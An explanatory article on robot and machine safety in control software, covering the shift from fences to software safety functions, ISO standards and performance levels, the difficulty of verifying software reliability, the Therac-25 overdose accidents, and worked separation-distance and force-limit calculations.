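# Robot safety in control software: why the code that protects people is hard to verify

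## How robot safety moved from fences into software

Robot safety is the part of machine safety that aims to keep robots from injuring the people around them. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools with enough speed and force to kill. For almost four decades after the first one entered a factory, the usual protection was a fence. Many robots now work in the open beside people, and functions in the control software protect those people by slowing or stopping the machine. Engineers call these safety functions, a term that covers any function of a machine that reduces a risk and whose failure could raise that risk. A switch that cuts the power when someone opens a gate is therefore also a safety function.

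### The fenced robot

George Devol invented the industrial robot in 1954 and General Motors put the first one to work in 1961, according to a short history by Ostermann, Huelke and Kahl (2013), German specialists in workplace safety. By the end of 2011, factories were using more than 1.1 million robots, most of them behind rigid fences. SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator of New South Wales, explains in its *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022) that a robot inside a closed cell can run at its highest speed and carry its heaviest loads without endangering anyone outside, but that the cell takes up floor space.

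The first person known to have been killed by a robot was Robert Williams, 25, who died on January 25, 1979, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He worked with a storage system, built by a division of Litton Industries, in which one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms fetched castings from tall racks. According to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026), the inventory system developed a fault and Williams had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of the rack, where the arm of a vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* describes the background differently, saying the robot was working too slowly. It also reports the family's claim that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $10 million. Litton later settled,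 then sought the money from Ford, which it accused of letting Williams into the rack without locking out the power. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), the Michigan Supreme Court held that Litton could not recover the money from Ford.

A gate that cut the power as Williams entered would probably have saved him. Fences with such gates became the standard remedy, and they work as long as people go through the gate. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a fence around a robot. Unhooking the fence would have disconnected the robot, but it was still running and its arm crushed him. Posch writes that his colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course, an American die-casting operator bypassed an interlocked entrance and crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The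 back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, killed him.

### Protection without a fence

Sensors began to replace some of the fencing at the end of the 1990s. Laser scanners were approved for safety use in 1998, and a camera system called SafetyEye followed in 2006. A scanner sweeps a beam across the floor around the robot and sends a stop signal when something enters a zone that an engineer has drawn in its software. Ostermann and colleagues call these devices "invisible fences" because they still keep the operator and the robot on opposite sides of a fixed border.

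Four techniques make that border less strict. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2016 companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, set the rules for these techniques.

The simplest is the monitored stop. When a person enters the robot's workspace, the robot stops but keeps its motors powered, while a monitoring system checks that it does not move. If the monitoring system develops a fault, the controller must cut the drive power at once. *Safety design process for collaborative robots* (Malm, 2022) takes this definition from the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. Once the person has left, the robot can resume more quickly than after an ordinary shutdown.

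In hand guiding, the operator moves the arm or the workpiece by hand and the robot follows. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops if the gap falls below a minimum distance, which depends partly on how long the arm takes to halt. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure of a collision below set limits. The controller typically does this by monitoring the torque in the joints and stopping the arm when the torque differs from what the planned motion should need.

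When something goes wrong, several of these techniques use a protective stop, an automatic halt triggered by a safety function. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. An emergency stop always removes the energy behind the hazard, whereas some protective stops leave the motors powered and rely on monitoring to keep the arm still.

The safety technique a workplace needs depends on how closely people and robots work together. SafeWork NSW's guidelines set a monitored stop as the minimum where the two work side by side without touching. If they share a workspace, the guidelines call for speed and separation monitoring together with power and force limiting, and they add hand guiding where the task requires contact. They also warn that a robot sold as a "cobot", short for collaborative robot, can still be dangerous. For example, an open blade makes an otherwise harmless arm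 dangerous.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 reflects the same conclusion and drops the term "collaborative robot". Under ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard for robot makers, only a whole application can count as collaborative, which includes the arm, its tool, its task and its surroundings. The new edition also shows how much protection has moved into the controller. According to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, an article by Universal Robots, a large maker of collaborative arms, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than twenty. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions clause by clause and finds that the design chapter roughly tripled in size, with new sections on software limits, stored safety parameters, communication between components and cybersecurity.

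### What an inspector can check

Anyone with a tape measure can check a fence's height, the gaps in it and its distance from the robot, and can open the gate to see whether the robot stops. Damage, such as a hole in the mesh, is easy to see.

A safety function can't be checked by looking at it, as a fence can. It relies on a sensor that must detect a person in whatever light, dust and clutter the factory has. It also relies on code, which is usually the manufacturer's and usually secret, and on safety settings, the stored numbers for speed, force, distance and zones that determine what the code does. If someone doubles a speed limit, the arm looks the same. An inspector can usefully walk up to the robot and watch it stop, but this shows only that it stopped that time, when approached from that side, with that load.

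The 2025 standard partly addresses the problem of settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that its section on parameters calls for means of verification such as checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from all the settings together. If it matches the one in the safety file, the settings have almost certainly not changed since the file was written, but a match does not show that they were correct in the first place.

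A fence is easy to check because it has one simple job, not because it is hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the advice to "build it in hardware instead" usually solves nothing, since a circuit that did everything the program does could be just as hard to validate. They grant that building in hardware may discourage complexity, though the system then does less. Robot makers moved safety functions into software because a fence cannot slow a robot down as a person approaches.

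### Performance levels and certification

The standards set grades for safety functions because nobody can judge one by looking at it. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. According to BSI (2023), the British standards body, a designer estimates how severe an injury could be and how likely it is, then uses those estimates to determine the level the function must reach. Each level corresponds to a range for the average number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect people. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, gives the range for level a.

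| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | below 1 in 10,000,000 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set level d as the general requirement for every robot. The 2025 edition keeps level d for most robots but allows level b for a new class of small ones. These have moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, and they stay within a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second.

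Engineers can calculate how reliable a design's physical parts are because relays, contacts and circuit boards have known failure rates. Using two parallel channels, each able to stop the robot alone, lowers the combined failure rate. Self-tests lower it further by detecting a failed channel before the other one fails.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal safety requirements before it is sold. Manufacturers do much of this work themselves. In other cases they need a notified body, an independent organisation that EU law authorises to assess conformity. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, makes the task easier because the law presumes that products following it meet the requirements it covers. The European version of ISO 10218-1 describes itself as "one voluntary means" of conforming and states that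 the presumption lasts only while the standard remains cited.

It also treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The manufacturer is responsible for the arm, and the integrator, the firm that installs the arm with a tool and a task, is responsible for the working cell. An assessment of the arm alone therefore cannot cover the values that the integrator enters later.

### Why software gets rules instead of a failure rate

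A relay fails because its contacts wear or its coil burns out, whereas software fails because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or code that produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the start of a system's life, and that in this sense "software reliability is meaningless", because a program either matches its specification or does not.

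They then qualified this. A program receives unpredictable inputs from the world, and occasionally one triggers a fault. From outside, the failures look random, so it makes sense to speak of a failure rate, but that rate is hard to measure.

Duplication works well for relays but helps much less with software. If both channels run the same program, they make the same mistake at the same moment. Separate teams can write separate versions, and Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this improved reliability, though by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and both teams' versions tend to fail on them.

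The standards therefore require a calculated probability for random hardware failure, but for software they mostly prescribe how people must develop it. They require written requirements, restrictions on how programmers may use the language, reviews, tests of each module and of the whole, and control over every later change, with stricter demands at higher levels. A practical advantage of prescribing a process is that an assessor can audit it. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard itself acknowledges such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

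Following a process does not show that the code is right, and Littlewood and Strigini put numbers on this objection. Suppose a development method has produced *n* products, all of which met their reliability target, and nobody had any prior view of how good the method was. The probability that the next product will also meet its target is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the eleventh product has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody measured the earlier successes. They concluded that a good process alone supports "only modest claims".

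Defenders of process rules can fairly argue that the rules are meant to prevent mistakes, not measure them, and that careful development does leave fewer mistakes in the software. But the grade on the certificate makes this less clear, because "performance level d" gives a single range of failure probabilities for hardware and software together, while the calculation behind it is based on the hardware.

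### How many hours a test would need

The alternative to trusting the process is to run the finished product and count failures. The upper limit for level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so a robot would have to run without any such failure for long enough to give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). The run has to be long enough that a robot sitting exactly at the limit would get through it by luck only 5% of the time:

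e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ

With λ at one in a million, *T* is about 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total. A fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days, or a little over a year if each robot worked one eight-hour shift a day. These figures assume no dangerous failures. One would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours, even before anyone tries to repair the fault.

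Butler and Finelli at NASA did this calculation for aircraft, where the target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The target for robots is far less strict, and a manufacturer with a large fleet could collect 3 million hours of operation. The NASA result therefore doesn't rule out measuring a robot's safety functions across a fleet, but it does rule out measuring them on a few laboratory machines before the product goes on sale.

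A program's failure-free record also gives limited assurance about its future. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion, after watching a program run for some period without failure, should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failure.

Butler and Finelli found that testing faster than real time, for example in simulation, helps only when the system receives inputs rarely. At one input a month, with a tenth of a second per test, testing to the aircraft target would take 16 days. At ten inputs a second, it would again take more than a million years. A function that monitors speed or distance takes new readings many times a second, so faster testing would help it little. The tester must also decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it. Failures on a factory floor can go uncounted, because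 a safety function that fails while nobody is in the way hurts no one and may leave no trace.

The calculation also applies only to software that doesn't change. A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program again for a long time without the repair causing a failure. If a manufacturer updates the safety software every three months, a 125-day failure-free run can't be completed before the next update, and the count has to restart unless someone can show by other means that the update didn't change the safety function.

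Finally, the hours count only for the conditions in which the robots ran. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A thousand arms stacking boxes in empty aisles provide little evidence about the same arm handing parts to a worker. Some faults cause errors only under very rare conditions. In data from several large computer systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Pooling a fleet's hours is also difficult because robots with identical code can have different tools, layouts and safety settings. Someone has to argue that hours logged under one configuration apply to a robot running under another.

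## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. It was not a robot, but its software moved heavy equipment into place and decided whether a dangerous beam could start. Its maker had left out hardware that protected patients on earlier models. No official body fully investigated the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

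### What the maker left out

A medical accelerator treats shallow tissue with a beam of electrons. For deeper tissue, it fires the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evens out. The flattener absorbs so much that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the 1993 article. On the Therac-25, a turntable carried the equipment for both modes. Its third position, the field light, used a mirror and a lamp to show where the beam would land. The main danger was that the machine would fire a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

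Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to existing machines for convenience. Both models kept the machines' interlocks, which are devices that block a dangerous action until a condition is met. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and relied on software for much of this protection. Eleven clinics in the United States and Canada installed one.

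A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, it would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happened less than about once every 900 hours.

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. Leveson and Turner collected far higher estimates for the doses in the Therac-25 accidents.

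| Date | Clinic | Estimated overdose (rads) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, lower than in 1987 | never established |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 | editing fault |
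| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | counter fault |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The last Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his.

### An edit made within eight seconds

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she was back at the command line. The terminal displayed "beam ready" and she started the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. Since it had only paused, she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did. The patient, already burned, was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so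 she didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

The computer ran several tasks at once, and they passed information to one another through shared variables. One variable held the chosen mode and energy in two bytes. The task that moved the turntable read one byte, and the routine that set up the beam read the other. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description, which they say leaves some questions open:

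1. The operator entered "x" and reached the command line, and the keyboard task set a flag meaning that data entry was complete.
2. The beam routine loaded the X-ray settings and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. During those seconds a delay routine ran several times. It checked for edits only while a second flag was on, and it cleared that flag during its first run.
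4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were up. The turntable task picked up the change, but the beam routine did not.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the beam routine found the data-entry flag still set and moved on without reading the mode again.

The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays. This was a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. The program appears not to have compared the two settings before the beam came on.

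### A counter that rolled over to zero

The second known fault caused the 1987 accident at Yakima. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command to move it to the treatment position. While the machine waited for such steps, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. According to Leveson and Turner, each run added one to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

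Class3 was a one-byte variable, so adding one to its maximum value of 255 returned it to zero. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th run. The operator gave the command at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position. AECL repaired the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed number on each run instead of adding to it.

This fault was hard to find by testing. If a command given at a random moment had a 1 in 256 chance of arriving when the counter was at zero, a tester who did not know about the counter would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Both faults were systematic, but triggering them depended on fractions of a second or on how fast someone typed.

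### Why the Therac-20 injured nobody

The Therac-20 contained the editing fault too. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, tried to reproduce the problem on the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Fuses and breakers on that machine had always tripped when a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. Borger found that beginners edited the treatment data in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits triggered the same bug and blew the fuses. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

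The Therac-20's protective circuits kept patients safe, but they also hid the software fault, because a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) notes that nobody told the designers of the Therac-25 about the shutdowns, and that the software seemed free of faults because the Therac-20 had a clean record. That record showed only that the whole machine, including its circuits, had not hurt anyone. AECL then reused some of the routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the circuits.

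### How investigators missed the software

*The Operator Interface*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, describes the machine's error messages, which consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 that the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators grew used to pressing "P". An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display was also wrong, because the overdose saturated the chambers that measured the beam and made them give a low reading.

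After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the failure and suspected that one of the microswitches that sensed the turntable's position had briefly failed. Its engineers found weaknesses in this system, since one wrong bit could give the computer an ambiguous position. AECL redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

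Hospitals relied on AECL's claim that it had made the machine safer. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had ruled out an overdose because of the promised improvement. AECL told them in writing that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the burns.

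At Tyler, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without seeing Malfunction 54 and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the beam struck a second patient in the face. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered every keystroke, and the two of them worked until they could produce the message. It appeared only when the edit was fast, and Hager had to practice to type quickly enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him about the speed. AECL then told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open.

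Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame a software error on a brief hardware failure. Unless the machine keeps a record of its internal state, nobody can tell afterwards whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the program gave a wrong command or a motor malfunctioned. Users asked AECL for such a record and for the source code. The company replied that the computer had too little memory to keep the record, and it refused to provide the source code.

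### What the safety analyses counted

AECL had done a safety analysis in March 1983, before any of the accidents. It used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard and works back through the failures that could cause it, with a probability for each. The analysis left out programming errors remaining after testing. It also assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances. On this basis AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

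Because the figures excluded programming errors, they could at best describe the hardware. At Tyler, a programming error left the beam with settings for the wrong mode.

A second analysis, after the accidents, did include software. Leveson and Turner report that AECL assigned every kind of software failure the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's past performance. They compare this to using one failure rate for every part of a car. AECL also hired a consultant to read the code for the most dangerous functions, and he found no path through it that would make them go wrong. But according to the final report, the inspection could not give high confidence for two functions, electron scanning and energy selection, because the code was complex, it used many variables and time was limited. AECL fitted interlocks independent of the computer for those two.

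### Repairing bugs and adding barriers

In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to tell clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the restriction lasted until August. The agency had concluded that software alone could not be trusted to keep the machine safe. AECL's repairs included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessively strong pulse, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

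Leveson and Turner argue against blaming such accidents on one bug, since complex software will always contain another. The order of events supports them, because repairing the editing fault would have left the counter fault in place. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the full set of changes planned after Tyler, which the company had not yet installed, would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. The pulse circuit would probably have been the change that prevented it, because the circuit reacts to a beam that is too strong, whatever the cause. A position sensor alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because the turntable was in a normal position for electron treatment.

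They also warn that a good record doesn't make reused code safe, because safety is a property of the whole system and not of the software. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, adds that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. A record can still be useful evidence if it covers what the code did as well as who was hurt. If someone had logged the Therac-20's blown fuses with the keystrokes that preceded them, the bug might have been found before AECL reused the code.

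The Therac-25 case may be unusual because both known faults were mistakes in the code. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. She draws on 30 years of accident investigations and reports but gives no count.

Software can still be a useful safeguard. Before each treatment, the Therac-25's software compared the settings the operator had made by hand with the patient's prescription, and blocked the beam if they differed. A fixed interlock cannot do that, because the right settings change from patient to patient. Leveson and Turner accept that engineers can build protection into software, but they hold that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

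In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) tested a software safeguard for the Therac-25. They built simple models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 and used model checking, which explores every sequence of steps a model allows. When the operator followed the expected routine, neither model fired X-rays without the flattener in place. When the researchers allowed extra keystrokes, so that the operator could go back and switch from electrons to X-rays, the Therac-20 model stayed safe but the Therac-25 model did not. They then changed only the Therac-25's terminal software. Once the "beam ready" message appeared, it ignored all keys until the turntable was in place. The repaired model tolerated as many deviations from the expected routine as the Therac-20 model.

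This is good evidence that a software safeguard can match a hardware interlock at the design level, but weaker evidence about a real machine, because the model assumes that the code does what the design specifies. The Therac-25 already had a software check on the turntable's position, but the software skipped it when a one-byte counter overflowed. The model doesn't include that counter, and the edit it simulates is in the opposite direction from the one at Tyler.

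The method also depends on someone thinking of the mistakes an operator could make. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to suggest these mistakes, or deviations, and a model checker to test them. For the Therac-25, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggested nine deviations, six of which the researchers judged physically possible. The checker found the machine safe against seven of the nine, but not against an operator selecting the mode again, the kind of edit involved in the Tyler accidents. The Therac-25 accidents are so widely known that GPT-5.2 may have been recalling them, so a machine with undiscovered faults would be a harder test.

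## A robot arm without a fence: safety that depends on stored settings

A robot arm that works beside people can injure someone even if its code, unlike the Therac-25's, has no faults, because the code acts on numbers that somebody entered for one workplace. For example, an arm on a table in a packing area might pick small parts off a slide and put them into boxes. Every few minutes a worker walks up, with no fence in the way, to inspect the boxes and refill the slide.

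### From a risk assessment to a list of numbers

Fischer, Haspl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sichere roboterbasierte Produktion*, a review of European rules, that the integrator becomes the legal manufacturer of the finished cell. The integrator must therefore assess the risk of the whole cell, including what the arm carries. In the part of its robot standard written for integrators, ISO (2025) contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

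Besides the severity of a possible injury, the required performance level depends on how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. Malm sets out the decisions that follow for a collaborative arm, using the 2011 edition of the standard:

1. If the arm could hit someone's head, or its tool could cut, pierce, crush or burn, the integrator adds protection outside the arm, such as a light curtain or a fence.
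2. If not, the integrator checks whether the arm's own safety functions reach level d and keep working after any single fault.
3. If they do, the integrator can rely on them, and lowers the speed, restricts the arm's space or pads its surfaces until any remaining collision would be mild enough.
4. If they do not, the integrator works out whether this task needs a lower level, and otherwise adds external devices such as scanners or touch sensors.

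The resulting list of safety settings for the packing arm would include a top speed, a maximum force, the borders of its working space and the distance at which it must stop for a person. The controller also needs the weight of the load and the position of the tool's tip.

### The separation distance

Suppose the integrator chooses speed and separation monitoring, with a laser scanner that watches the floor. The standard calls the minimum gap that this technique must maintain the protective separation distance. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved it into an annex that is binding on anyone who follows the standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) reproduce it in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*:

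S_p(t₀) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_p(t₀) is the protective separation distance at the present time, t₀.
- S_h is the part due to the person's change of location while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the part due to the robot's reaction time, meaning the distance it covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance once it brakes.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
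- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, which comes from the sensor's measurement tolerance.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats it as negligible, at about 0.1 millimetres.

A person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × (T_r + T_s) metres before the robot stops, where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. A robot moving at speed v_r covers v_r × T_r before it brakes. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so it covers another ½ × v_r × T_s.

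In this example, the packing arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.3 seconds, and C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.3 metres. The second column shows the same arm with a heavier load, which raises its stopping time to 0.5 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Stops in 0.3 s | Stops in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking (S_h) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| Robot reacting (S_r) | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
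| Robot braking (S_s) | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 m |
| Allowances (C + Z_d + Z_r) | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total (S_p) | 1.19 m | 1.61 m |

The heavier load adds 0.42 metres to the required distance, and about three quarters of that is the extra distance the worker walks while the arm is still stopping. Nothing in the cell looks different, because the arm follows the same path at the same speed and the scanner works as before. But if the stored distance is still 1.19 metres and the worker walks straight in, the arm will still be moving when they make contact. Its speed would be about 0.14 metres per second if none of the allowance were needed, and about 0.46 if all of it were.

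The integrator could enlarge the zone or slow the arm down. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula around to give the highest safe speed at a measured distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking rate and C is all the allowances together. With the light load, the arm may move at 1 metre per second when the worker is 1.19 metres away and at about 0.52 metres per second when the worker is 0.8 metres away. It must stand still when the worker is 0.46 metres away. With the heavy load, it may move at only 0.68 metres per second when the worker is 1.19 metres away.

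Many cells use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows linearly as a person in the outer field gets closer, and stops when someone enters the inner field. The most important settings are therefore the borders of the two fields. This method uses only the current distance between the person and the robot, which can shrink considerably while the robot brakes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses this by predicting the smallest distance during braking and building it into the controller as a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps a system within safe limits.

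The worked example is favourable. Malm says a robot usually takes 0.4 to 1.25 seconds to stop, which would raise the total to between 1.40 and 3.19 metres if everything else stayed the same. He also allows 0.85 to 1.2 metres for a person's reach alone, with the larger figure for sensors that detect people at floor level. An integrator may use the arm's actual speed in the formula only if the function that monitors this speed is reliable enough, and must otherwise assume the arm's maximum speed.

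The inputs also drift after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, load, surface condition, wear and dirty sensors as causes, and works through a case in which several inputs worsen together. Weaker braking adds 0.70 metres to the required distance, a reaction time 60 milliseconds longer adds 0.156, and greater sensor uncertainty adds 0.10. The required distance rises from about 1.90 metres to 2.86, so a person 2 metres away is 0.86 metres too close. The paper recommends comparing measurements taken during operation with the validated range, instead of putting them into the formula as if they were exact.

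The 2025 edition partly addresses the problem of heavy loads. Hartmann and colleagues list two new safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. If the packing arm had a stopping-time limit of 0.3 seconds, its controller would have to hold it to 0.6 metres per second with the heavy load. The protection would therefore depend on another setting, because the controller would need the correct figure for the load. For robots without these functions, the standard requires the maker to measure stopping at 33, 66 and 100 percent of full speed, load and reach, so the integrator can at least look up the figures.

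### Force and pressure limits

The worker who refills the slide has to come within reach of the arm, and the robot would pack very little if it stopped at every visit. The integrator may therefore allow contact and use power and force limiting. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps part of the body against something solid, from transient contact, in which it strikes a part of the body that is free to recoil.

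ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for 29 regions of the body, based on thresholds of pain, and the 2025 edition kept the values. They are in an annex that is formally only informative, but Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential in practice because the main text refers to it. Malm reproduces some of the limits for quasi-static contact:

| Point on the body | Force (newtons) | Pressure (newtons per cm²) |
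|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 160 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Palm | 140 | 260 |
| Kneecap | 220 | 220 |

The limits for transient contact are twice as high. However, Malm treats any impact to the head as unacceptable, even though ISO/TS 15066 gives a value for it. The specification also requires designers to prevent contact with the skull, eyes, ears, larynx and face "whenever reasonably practicable".

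A flat surface usually reaches the force limit first, while a narrow one usually reaches the pressure limit first. If the gripper's edge has an area of half a square centimetre, a push of 60 newtons against the breastbone reaches the pressure limit, although it is less than half the permitted force. A force setting of 140 newtons could therefore be right for one gripper but too high for another.

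An arm cannot cancel an impact that is over before its controller reacts, so the integrator also has to limit its speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* derives the limit by treating the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the part of the body, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and of that body part. The permitted speed also depends on the load the robot carries. If a heavier load raised m_r from 15 to 25 kilograms, and m_h were 40 kilograms, the permitted speed would fall by about 16 percent.

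Malm calculates that an arm weighing 33.5 kilograms with a 10-kilogram load would reach the 65-newton limit for the face at just 0.12 metres per second. Integrators therefore have a strong reason to arrange the cell so that heads stay out of the arm's path. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators typically set one constant speed low enough for the worst possible collision at the workplace, which makes the robot slow even when nobody is near. The paper proposes locating people's body parts with cameras and letting the arm speed up when all of them are far enough away. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often remain the better choice for faster work.

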